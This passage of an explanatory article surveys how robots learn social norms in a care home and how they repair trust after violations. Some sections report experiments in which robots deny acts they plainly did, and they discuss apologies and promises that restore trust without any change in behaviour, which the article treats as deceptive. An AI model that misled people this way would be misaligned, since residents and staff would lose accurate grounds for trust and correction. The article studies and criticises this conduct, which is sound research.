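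The models were much closer to people at explaining an error than at noticing one. Similarly, in *NormAct*, planners followed norms far more often once someone had pointed out the relevant facts. However, the wrong reasons and corrections came from other segments with different kinds of error, so a model could sometimes rule them out just because they didn't fit the conversation.

SHREC measures agreement with the students' judgements of a robot's conversation. It doesn't test navigation, and the labels don't come from the people who were talking to Jibo. The vision-language models that worked from still images received only 15 frames per segment, so they could easily miss a short pause or glance. The strongest models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly old when the results appeared in July 2026, so newer ones may do better.

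### A frown at the evening news

Suppose the care robot has learned the television norm. With the penalties from the earlier example, the front path totals 7.2 and the back path totals 5, so the robot goes behind the chairs.

One evening, as the robot passes behind the chairs, a resident frowns at a television report that the local hospital is closing. The robot detects the frown correctly but attributes it to its route, so it adds a penalty of 1 for passing behind the chairs while the television is on. The same thing happens on the next two evenings, which raises the back path's total to 8. Because of this falsely learned rule, the robot violates the actual norm on the fourth evening by driving in front of the screen.

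The robot's mistake was to ignore how often the resident would have frowned anyway. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that she objects to it passing behind her. As in the earlier example, it assumes that people react to 60% of the acts they object to and 5% of the acts they don't. After one frown, Bayes' rule gives

P(objects | frown) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57

But suppose there is a 50% chance that something on the news will make her frown while the robot is passing. If she objects to the route, the chance of a frown is then 80%, because the news accounts for half of the 40% of cases in which she would not have reacted to the robot. If she doesn't object, the chance is 50%. The same frown now gives

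P(objects | frown) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15

The robot can estimate how often she frowns at the news by watching her while it is parked at its charging dock. It can also check the order of events, since a frown that began before the robot set off cannot be a reaction to its route.

A robot that doesn't know how often she frowns can ask her. How much it learns depends on the question and on how frank she is. The table assumes that if she doesn't mind the route, she says so 95% of the time.

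| After the frown | Probability that she objects to the route |
|---|---|
| The robot asks nothing | 57% |
| "Did my route bother you?" "No." (She would admit it 90% of the time) | 12% |
| "Did my route bother you?" "No." (She would admit it 50% of the time) | 41% |
| "Is something wrong?" "They're closing the hospital." | About 10% |

A polite "no" leaves a lot of doubt, because someone who did mind might say the same. The open question works better here because her answer explains the frown. The frown is then no longer evidence against the route, and the probability returns to roughly where it started. The open question also avoids suggesting a complaint that she might agree to out of politeness.

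However, a robot that talks over the news to ask a question is also annoying. If it asked after every alarm from a detector like the one in the second ERR@HRI competition, more than four out of five questions would be unnecessary. It should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does next, and preferably wait for a break in the programme.

### Working out which feature was wrong

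If the resident says she did mind, the robot still has to find out whether it came too close, drove too fast or made too much noise. People can teach it by correcting it, but they may not know which part of their preference it has failed to learn.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose a method called ASQ that finds likely gaps in the original demonstrations. Imagine that care assistants steered the robot behind the chairs ten times, always about a metre away but at very different speeds. Perhaps speed doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they were concentrating on the distance. Merker and colleagues represent these two possibilities separately by extending the maximum-entropy formula:

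P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i f_i(path))

Here f_i is a feature such as speed, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. If β_i is zero, θ_i drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations contain no information about whether the feature matters.

ASQ then works as follows:

1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task.
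2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varied across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't affect the choice of path.
3. It finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.
4. It names those features, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
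5. It learns the weights again. For the named features, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations, and for the others, mainly on the old ones.

In simulations, ASQ usually learned the intended reward faster than methods that queried random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Before demonstrating, people either got no guidance, watched the arm carry out what it had learned so far, or were told which feature it was uncertain about.

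The researchers scored each learned reward by the true quality of the movements it ranked highest, normalised by the range from worst to best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people watched the arm first. People who had watched the arm often misidentified what it was missing.

These changes are small, and the benefit depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations as well as on the explanation. When the robot named the feature but weighted all the demonstrations equally, the score fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied ASQ's weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by telling the robot what people had been attending to, which let it use their demonstrations better. It did not reduce people's reported workload,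 and equal numbers of people preferred the explanation and watching the arm first.

The study also made the robot's job easier than it would be in practice. The explanation always named the right feature. The researchers also told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so the study didn't test whether a question can reveal that somebody is indifferent to one. ASQ was designed to repair incomplete demonstrations rather than to interpret a frown, but a care robot could ask a similar question after someone frowns, such as "How fast should I pass behind you?"

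### Changing the list of features

ASQ can only ask about features that are already on the robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that lets people change the list in ordinary language. A language model applies up to three operations to what they say:

- ADD creates a missing feature and writes the code to measure it.
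- GENERALIZE makes a feature broader.
- MASK removes a feature that seems irrelevant.

If a resident says "Don't block the telly!", ADD could create a feature for blocking the television, and GENERALIZE could extend it to any screen that people are watching. If the robot had been keeping away from the curtain for no reason, MASK could remove the curtain feature. The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations.

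MASK could also undo the false rule about the news. If the resident said she did not mind the robot passing behind her, the robot could drop the feature entirely instead of waiting for enough good experiences to bring its penalty back to zero. But the language model selects the relevant features, so it could also remove one that matters. Engineers should probably prevent it from changing safety constraints, such as slowing down near walking frames.

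In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX's average scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

Twelve people then tried FLEX and two simpler methods. They watched a simulated robot arm next to the movement it was supposed to make, and typed corrections over five rounds. They rated FLEX better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant. The researchers used simulation because some of the simpler methods made the arm move erratically. They later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward, although nobody corrected a physical robot while it was moving.

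The researchers also chose the preferences that participants taught, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Most people share these preferences, so a language model can easily infer the reason behind a correction. FLEX works less well for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which is a serious limitation for local norms like leaving the chair by the door empty before supper. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly somebody feels. If a resident says "Stay even further away", it can identify that distance matters, but it doesn't use her words to increase the weight on distance.

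### Checking before acting

A robot can avoid some violations by checking an instruction before it acts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*WSM-Aware HRI*, 2026) built a system that looks for a *world-state mismatch*, a conflict between the assumptions behind an instruction and what the robot can verify. For example, someone who sends the robot into a bedroom may not know that there is a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door.

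A language model first lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence needed to check them. The robot collects this evidence from its sensors, from connected devices such as a smart television, or from stored rules about privacy and permission. The model then revises its list, and the system keeps only the conflicts that the evidence supports. Depending on the type of conflict, the robot may ask a question, refuse, suggest an alternative or help people reach an agreement. It puts safety first, then norms, then coordination between people, and efficiency last.

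In the common room, such a system could check whether the television was on before the robot planned its delivery, but it would still need a stored norm that made this relevant to the route. It also doesn't learn from people's reactions, so a resident's objection to the route wouldn't change the stored norm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten staged scenes, five times each, and compared its decisions with the agreed judgements of three people with backgrounds in robotics or human-robot interaction. The system matched the judges on the type of conflict in 88% of the 50 trials and on the response in 84%. A language model that gathered no evidence matched them on the type of conflict in 46% of trials.

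In a separate text-only test, the system found the expected conflict in 58 of 60 trials when it received information from connected devices, and in 10 of 60 when it didn't. The difference is unsurprising, because that information often included the deciding fact, such as that a light was already off. The researchers supplied it as text, so the test doesn't show how well the system would handle missing or faulty readings from real devices.

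They also did not test it with ordinary users, who might find some of its questions and refusals annoying. It did worst in the two scenes where people wanted different things, giving the expected response in three of five trials for each scene. In one of them, a parent told the robot to turn off the television and a child told the robot to leave it on.

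## Apology, explanation and compensation after a violation

Suppose the robot has driven in front of the television, six residents have complained, and it has backed out of the way. It can now say something or carry on with its delivery. Anything a robot says or does to restore people's trust after a failure is called *trust repair*. Most experiments compare a few standard responses, which give people different reasons to expect better behaviour next time.

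| Response | In the common room | What residents can infer about the next delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I blocked the television." | The robot has registered that it did something wrong, but may not know how to avoid it |
| Denial | "I didn't block the television." | The robot has no reason to change its route |
| Explanation | "I didn't notice that the television was on." | It will probably do the same again until someone fixes the cause |
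| Promise | "Next time I'll go behind the chairs." | It will take the other route, which residents can check |
| Compensation | It rewinds the programme | It recognises what they lost, but may take the same route |
| Silence | It drives on | Nothing |

Researchers often combine these responses. Many of the "apologies" in their experiments also contain an explanation or a promise.

### A broken promise

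In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played ten rounds of a tablet game against the humanoid robot NAO. Players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally, one player received a power-up, which they could use to score extra points or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, the robot promised not to freeze the person's ship, but then froze it during that round.

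For about half the participants, the robot then exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested a lack of ability. For the others, it cried "Yes! You're immobilized!", which suggested a lack of integrity. After the round, it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pressing the button. In the next round, each participant received a power-up and could take revenge.

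| How the robot presented the act | What it said afterwards | Participants who froze the robot at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Apology | 14.3% |
| Mistake | Denial | 28.6% |
| Deliberate | Apology | 30.0% |
| Deliberate | Denial | 60.0% |

Freezing the robot earned participants an average of 58 points, while the other power-up earned 90, so freezing it was usually a poor way to win. Many who froze the robot at the first chance said they wanted to get back at it. The difference between the mistake and the deliberate act had disappeared by the second and third chances.

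At the end of the game, people who had seen an apparent mistake trusted the robot more if it had apologised than if it had denied the act (3.54 against 2.73 on a seven-point scale, a large effect size of 0.89). After the deliberate act, trust did not differ significantly between the apology and the denial. People were more convinced that the robot had lied if it apologised, presumably because it admitted breaking its promise.

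Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with human job candidates in 2004. When an accountant was accused of not knowing the tax code, people trusted him more if he apologised, but when he was accused of deliberately filing a false return, they trusted him more if he denied it. Sebo and colleagues explain that a single dishonest act reveals a lot about someone's integrity, while a single mistake reveals little about their ability. But Kim and colleagues also found that a denial backfires if it turns out to be false. The care robot has six witnesses, so denial would be a bad choice even if honesty didn't matter.

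The experiment by Sebo and colleagues is good evidence that an apology works better than a denial after an apparent mistake. It can't show how much trust the apology restored, because the game had no group in which the robot stayed silent and the researchers measured trust only at the end.

### Errors and choices

A robot that explains a violation has to reveal whether it made a mistake or a choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations with 44 students. Each student went on two simulated military missions with a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, that was supposed to guide them around explosives. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of them.

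After one explosion, the partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged exposing the student to danger. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence and integrity.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
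|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed an error, perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. When it said it had made a choice, perceived ability recovered a little but perceived benevolence fell further. The results were similar for the soldier and the robot, although both were only characters on a screen.

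The two explanations also differed in that only the first included an admission of failure, so a partner that said "I was wrong to choose the quickest route" might have done better. Some students seemed to blame the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

For the robot described earlier, whose designer set the penalty for blocking the screen too low, the true explanation is "I was late, so I took the short way." Residents would probably react better to "I didn't notice you were watching," but that would be false. If the true explanation leads them to think the robot gives less weight to their programme than to its schedule, they are right. Kox and colleagues likewise argue that people's trust should match what their partner is like, which sometimes means trusting it less.

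Explaining a choice can help a robot regain trust if people accept the reason. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that, halfway through, declined to come and help. It told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.3 in the first group and 4.7 in the second, then recovered to 6.2 and 7.9 by the end of the game.

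Some of this difference may come from the rudeness of the reply "I'm busy." Still, the robot in this game put someone else's safety first, whereas the partner in the military missions put speed ahead of the student's own safety. Residents would probably distinguish in a similar way between a robot that blocked the screen to reach someone choking and one that was late with a parcel.

### Making up for the loss

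Compensation may work better than anything the robot can say. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down during a shared task, by performing poorly or by committing a moral violation. It responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing people's trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort.

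*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had seemed to lack competence or integrity. Generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies.

Compensation undoes some of the harm, which an apology alone does not. For example, the care robot could rewind a recorded quiz, though it couldn't do much about a live one. But if it handed out biscuits every time it took the shorter route and blocked the screen, residents might reasonably conclude that it considered blocking the screen acceptable as long as it compensated them.

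### The third wrong box

A robot that is still learning will probably need to apologise more than once. *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) studied repeated mistakes with 100 people in a virtual warehouse. A robot brought each person ten boxes, and the person checked the serial numbers. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each error, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to do better or said nothing. Each person got the same response all three times.

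The response accounted for about 9% of the variation in lost trust after the first error, 5% after the second and 2% after the third, and none of these effects was statistically significant. But with only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

After the second error, promises worked better for people with a more positive attitude to working with robots. Attitude made no clear difference after the first or third error, so this finding needs replicating. The robot promised, "I'll do better next time and get the right box," but then brought two correct boxes and another wrong one, so by the third promise people had good reason to doubt it.

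The researchers later ran a larger version with 400 people, comparing apologies, denials and promises with silence and with a robot that made no errors. Apologies and denials worked better for people who thought the robot was capable of feelings, and kept working for them after several errors. Whether people thought the robot could act on intentions made no clear difference. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so people who thought the robot could feel may also have differed in other ways, such as how readily they forgive.

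Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes another experiment by the same researchers, in which 240 people worked with a robot that used apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the University of Michigan, Robert concluded that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs. Jared Wadley's account for the university adds that people may start to work around a robot they no longer trust, so a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get to show it.

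This conclusion may be too pessimistic for a care home, where the robot has months to improve. In the experiment with 100 people, only one box remained after the third error, so the experiment could test a one-sentence apology but not whether sustained good behaviour restores trust.

### A sad face and an apology

The robots in these warehouse and military experiments existed only on a screen. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) used a real four-legged robot with an arm and a small display. It fetched foam bricks for 30 people or counted the bricks left in a store. It showed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

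| Trust (0–100) | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The robot's apology for failing to fetch the bricks improved people's impression of its friendliness more than of its competence. This makes sense, since a sad face is not evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time.

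Nobody experienced a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Every apology also came with a sad face, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the expression. The recovery looks partial only when compared with the high point after a success. After the first apology, trust returned almost exactly to 65.3, the level people reported before working with the robot.

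### Why the results conflict

Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier experiments on robots' apologies and found three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they had no effect and one in which they made things worse. The results for explanations were also mixed.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies called different things apologies. In the warehouse, the apology was one sentence about a wrong box. In the asteroid game, the robot also accepted responsibility and promised not to do it again, and in the brick experiment it looked sad and asked for a second chance. The studies also compared apologies with different alternatives, and the same apology could easily seem effective next to an infuriating denial but useless next to silence.

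Whether an apology helps also depends on the type of violation. In the asteroid game, the same robot gained trust when it apologised for an apparent mistake instead of denying it, but apologising for an apparently deliberate act had no clear benefit.

The result can also depend on when researchers ask about trust. In the firefighting game, the explanation had almost no effect at first but made a difference of 1.7 points by the end. If the researchers had stopped straight after the refusal, they would have concluded that explanations don't work. When the robot speaks may be equally important. Webb and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues in which fewer people followed an emergency guide robot if it tried to repair trust after a violation than if it tried during the violation. An experiment with only one error also can't show whether the tenth apology still works.

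The choice of questionnaire can hide an effect. In the military missions, the partner's explanation of its choice raised perceived ability and lowered perceived benevolence, but the average of the three ratings was 2.9 both before and after, so a single trust score would have shown no change. Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In the asteroid game, the robot that denied a deliberate act provoked by far the most revenge, but people's trust in it at the end was not significantly different from their trust in the other robots.

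### From wrong boxes to bad manners

Most of these studies use task errors or broken promises, and few use breaches of etiquette. Esterwood and Robert (2022) point out in their review that researchers had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot ignoring feedback or acting against someone's wishes. For example, a robot that keeps driving in front of the television after residents complain is both ignoring their feedback and acting against their wishes.

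Some of the results probably apply in the common room too. Residents, like the players and students in these experiments, will want to know whether the robot made a mistake or didn't care. Denial should work at least as badly as it did in the laboratory, because everyone in the room saw what happened.

The warehouse results are a poorer guide to the common room. Someone checking boxes needs to know whether the next serial number will be right, and an apology gives them almost no evidence of that. In the common room, residents doubt whether the robot recognises a rule they expect everyone to follow, and an apology shows it has at least registered the rule. People also expect an apology from anyone who blocks their view, so a robot that drives off in silence breaks a second norm. Apologies may therefore matter more after a breach of manners than after a warehouse error.

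A spoken apology can itself be a nuisance. If a robot passes in front of a screen while people are watching a quiz and stops there to apologise, it blocks their view for longer and talks over the programme. It would do better to move out of the way first and then say a quick "sorry", or to save the apology for a break in the programme.

A public apology may also support the norm the robot broke, even if it does little for anyone's trust in the robot. In the common room, a visitor who hears the robot apologise for crossing in front of the television learns that doing so is unacceptable there. These experiments could not measure this effect because each participant dealt with the robot alone.

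The participants' youth is another reason for caution. They averaged about 21 years old in the asteroid game, 23 in the military missions and 27 in the brick experiment. Elderly residents who live with the same robot every day may be more patient with it or more tired of its apologies.

### Apologies that change behaviour

In all these experiments, researchers scripted both the robot's mistakes and its apologies. The warehouse robot would have brought the wrong ninth box whatever it had said after the sixth. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 articles from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems. Sixty-six were experiments with people, and only two were technical work on how a system might apologise or how researchers could simulate this.

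Harland and colleagues list twelve components of a human apology, including accepting responsibility, expressing regret, offering repair and resolving to improve. The last is *demonstration*, which means doing what the apology promised. In their example, a server who was looking at a phone spills coffee on a customer's book. As part of the apology, the server offers to replace the book and promises to put the phone away. The demonstration is doing both.

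They argue that a machine can apologise in this fuller sense only if it can work out what it did wrong, explain it and adapt its behaviour. It must also be able to detect the offence, unless somebody reports it. A robot that can revise its reward function after a complaint already has part of what it needs.

*AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, describes an algorithm called Act-Assess-Apologise that connects an apology to a change in behaviour. A simulated robot has to collect rubbish from a living room without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. The researchers designed two rooms in which the robot couldn't do all three.

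During training, the robot learns several ways of doing the task, each suited to different priorities among its objectives, without knowing what its user cares about. After training, it watches the user's reaction to each action. If the user becomes upset, the robot checks which objective it has just harmed, apologises using a template and gives that objective a higher priority. It needs no further training because it only switches to behaviour it has already learned.

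The priorities work through thresholds, illustrated here with invented numbers for the common room. As in the earlier delivery example, the front path scores 90 for the delivery and the back path scores 82. The front path loses 50 points for blocking the screen, and the back path loses 50 for passing close to the woman who dislikes it.

| Path | Delivery | Screen | Distance from the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
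| Front | 90 | −50 | 0 |
| Back | 82 | 0 | −50 |

Suppose the delivery threshold is 80 and the other two thresholds start at −50. Both paths meet all three, so the robot takes the front path, which has the higher delivery score. When the residents complain, the robot apologises and raises the screen threshold to 0. Only the back path meets this, so the robot goes behind the chairs from then on. It changes its route after a single complaint, whereas a robot that gradually adjusts its weights might need several.

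When the woman complains, the robot raises her threshold to 0 too, and now neither path meets all three thresholds. The robot considers its objectives in a fixed order (the delivery, then the screen, then the woman), so it will keep going behind the chairs, upsetting her and apologising every day.

Something very similar happened in one of the simulated rooms, where the user cared about both the table and the cat. In every run, the robot protected the table, ran over the cat's tail, apologised and then ran over the tail again. It gave 800 apologies in total and correctly identified the offence 99% of the time. The apologies were at least accurate about the robot's limits, because the algorithm's template has it say that it can't improve any further.

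The results were better for users who cared about only one of the two. After the robot apologised, it harmed that objective significantly less often in both rooms. But in one room, it often spared the table by not collecting the rubbish. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable when the harm is serious, but a care-home robot that did the same would leave residents without their parcels.

The simulation was also much easier than a real home. The user never became upset for unrelated reasons, and the robot always knew the user's mood. Even so, the robot struggled to identify the offence when the table and the cat were close together. A real robot that changed its priorities after one complaint could also change them after the user frowned at something unrelated, such as the news. No people judged the apologies, so nobody knows whether they would have restored trust.

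### Whether a robot's apology manipulates people

If a robot's words restore people's trust but its behaviour stays the same, people will trust it more than they should. A care robot that said "It won't happen again" without changing its route would be making a false promise, and residents who believed it would be less likely to ask the staff to fix the problem. In the brick experiment, an apology raised trust by about eight points before the robot's behaviour had improved. Sebo and colleagues, whose robot denied things it had plainly done, warn designers to be cautious about repairing trust through deception.

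A deeper objection is that a machine cannot apologise at all. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *Chatbot apologies* that people apologise to express remorse and take responsibility. They argue that chatbots produce apologies by echoing what people say and probably aren't the kind of agent that can do either, and they call the result "bullshit". The same argument would apply to a robot that uses a language model to talk. An apology might also encourage residents to blame the robot for something its manufacturer decided, such as the penalty its software assigns to blocking a screen.

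People often apologise without remorse. Someone who squeezes past others in a cinema says "sorry" out of politeness, and nobody feels deceived. A robot's brief "sorry" could work the same way for small offences and for residents who regard the robot as a machine. But in the experiment with 400 people, apologies worked better for those who thought the robot could have feelings. If they were wrong, some of the apology's effect may have come from a false belief, which a sad face would probably encourage.

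A better reply is an informative apology. The robot could say, "I blocked your view. When the television is on, I'll go behind the chairs." This doesn't depend on the robot having feelings. If it has already updated its priorities, both sentences are true, and the residents can check the second at the next delivery. Magnus and colleagues might still deny that this is an apology, but the residents would learn what they need to know.

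The robot should therefore change its plan before it speaks. It can run its planner with the new priorities and promise to go behind the chairs only if the planner returns that route. If no acceptable route exists, it should say so, as the robot in the living room did. "I can't reach the window without passing close to your chair" is less soothing than a promise, but it gives the woman a reason to ask someone to move the furniture.

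An apology isn't always misleading when the robot's behavior stays the same. Suppose the robot blocks the screen once in a hundred deliveries because its camera fails, and after seeing it happen, residents expect it every other day. An apology that reassures them would make their expectations more accurate. The same apology would mislead them if the robot were going to block the screen again the next day. Staff could check whether an apology is misleading by asking residents how often they expect the robot to block the screen and comparing their answers with how often it does.

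## What norm learning shows about values nobody specified

So far the care-home robot has only had to learn manners. Some researchers argue that AI systems should learn much more important values in the same way. They say that no designer can list everything a community expects, but that communities show what they expect by how they respond to people's conduct. They conclude that an AI system should learn to interpret those responses, as a newcomer does.

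### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. Economists have long accepted that contracts can rarely cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything, each extra clause takes effort to write, and courts can't verify some of the things the parties care about. The parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it once they know more. Designers of reward functions face similar problems, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider errors in reward functions routine and largely unavoidable.

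They illustrate this with an example from Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase appears in its path. The robot earns points only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A worker paid by the box would walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*.

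Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't want designers to build in a rule about vases, because whether breaking one matters depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if those people believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want the robot to predict whether the community would judge an act wrongful and, if so, to count that as a loss.

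The economics of contracts also suggests a simpler precaution, which is to weaken the incentive for whatever is measured. When an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part lead people to neglect the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend their lessons on test practice. The delivery robot lost one point per second, so a penalty of 5 for blocking the screen was too small to make it take an 8-second detour. If it lost only half a point per second, the detour would lose it only 4 points and the same penalty would be enough. The robot would probably be less punctual, but the designer could be less precise about each norm.

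The strongest part of the argument is that nobody can write the full list, though language models have made this less pressing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) recall in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that researchers once expected it to be hard to teach a cleaning robot to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Language models can already make this distinction. But the planners in *NormAct* often failed to apply their knowledge of norms, and no model could have advance information about the chair by the door.

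### Why pointless rules may be useful

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that a robot should learn silly rules like the one about the chair as well as the rules that matter. They claim that silly rules, which don't directly affect anyone's welfare, make a community's whole system of norms more robust and easier to read.

Suppose someone steals from a resident's room once a year, and someone sits in the forbidden chair once a week. Each year, a new resident has one chance to see whether people enforce the rule against theft, but 52 chances to see whether they enforce the rule about the chair. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes an earlier computational experiment that tested whether silly rules like the one about the chair help a group. After a shock to members' confidence that the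 group could enforce its important rules, groups with silly rules maintained their size better, provided that the silly rules were not too burdensome. The paper extends the idea to agents that learn through reinforcement.

This is a good reason for a robot not to drop a rule just because it seems pointless, but it is weaker evidence about what the robot can learn from the rule. The experiment was a simulation, and people in a real home might scold anyone who takes the chair yet ignore bullying. The robot also can't learn from the chair rule which important rules the home has.

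### Sanctions as penalties or as information

Researchers who agree that sanctions sustain norms disagree about how. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's research agenda for the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a theory in which self-interested agents avoid whatever the group reliably punishes. In this theory, group members coordinate punishment by sharing a classification of acts as acceptable or unacceptable.

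Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, also define norms by patterns of sanctioning, but they model a person as something like a language model that keeps predicting how someone of their kind would act in the circumstances, rather than as an agent that maximises a reward. A sanction is information that changes the prediction. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately teaches the friend what people expect of prime ministers, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister.

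Under one theory, a robot would avoid passing in front of the television because complaints lose it points, while under the other it would do so because complaints have taught it that robots here go round the back. Leibo and colleagues argue that their account is simpler because nobody has to specify what each person wants. However, it starts with people who have already absorbed a culture, and the researchers accept that it explains less about where culture first came from. It is also flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, which makes it hard to test. Its most useful contribution here is probably the point about bystanders, because a robot that treats a sanction only as a penalty has no reason to learn from sanctions against others.

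### What a community's reactions leave out

Reactions are a biased sample of what people mind, because some people complain much more than others. Suppose a headmaster complains about 80% of the things that bother him, while his shy neighbour complains about 10%. He minds the robot's humming, and she minds the robot entering her room without knocking. After 100 incidents of each kind, the robot has heard 80 complaints about humming and 10 about not knocking. If it only counts complaints, it will treat humming as eight times as important.

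If the robot knows how often each of them speaks up, it can correct for this. Dividing 80 by 0.8 and 10 by 0.1 gives 100 grievances each. Staff could help it estimate these rates by asking residents in private. But the correction doesn't work for someone who never complains, since a record of no complaints fits any number of grievances. People with less power are more likely to never complain, such as a resident who depends on the care assistant she would have to complain about.

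Some serious wrongs draw no reaction because nobody sees them. If a care assistant steals from a resident with dementia, the victim may not realise it and others may never find out. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell answer this well by borrowing Adam Smith's idea of an *impartial spectator*, an imagined observer who is fair and well informed. Smith's moral person avoids doing anything that deserves blame, even if nobody will blame them. A robot that has seen how residents react to thefts they discover could therefore classify a secret theft correctly by predicting what they would condemn if they knew about it.

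The impartial spectator is less helpful when residents disagree. In one of the agenda's examples, an AI agent buys goods for a retailer, and a supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group or a political party. One community might want the agent to drop the supplier, while another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose new institutions, such as citizen assemblies and juries, to settle such questions. These bodies would write standards, produce training examples, and answer agents' questions while the agents work.

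A residents' committee could do the same for the care robot. This seems sensible, and it matches the way a judge fills a gap in a contract. But the robot would then learn some of the most disputed norms from a written decision instead of from reactions, and a committee can outvote the one resident whom a rule hurts.

### Unjust norms

Suppose the residents grumble whenever the robot asks a man to help clear the tables, but never when it asks a woman. After a few weeks, a robot that learns norms well will ask only women, which is unfair even though its learning has worked as intended.

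The example is fairly plausible. Leibo and colleagues' 2024 paper cites research by Babcock and colleagues showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. Under the heading "pathological appropriateness", it adds that people once considered slavery appropriate and that a sense of propriety can suppress political dissent. Their 2026 paper also notes that some norms persist because of entrenched power.

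A robot can make such a norm harder to change. Leibo and colleagues argue that one person can't change an established norm because everyone else's behaviour keeps confirming it. They cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a minority could change a whole group's convention once it reached about 25%. In a group of 20 people, that is five reformers. Adding four robots that always followed the prevailing norm would raise the number to six, if people treated the robots as members. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the related worry that a robot learning norms from training data such as children's stories may keep alive customs that people have since abandoned.

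Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want AI agents to help punish violators, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. They argue that otherwise people who deal mainly with machines will have less reason to behave well. Such enforcement may make sense for laws that a democracy has passed, but a robot in the care home that enforced the norms it had learned might scold a woman for refusing to clear the tables. Current models are also too unreliable to enforce norms, since even the best one in NormGym described many rules that didn't exist.

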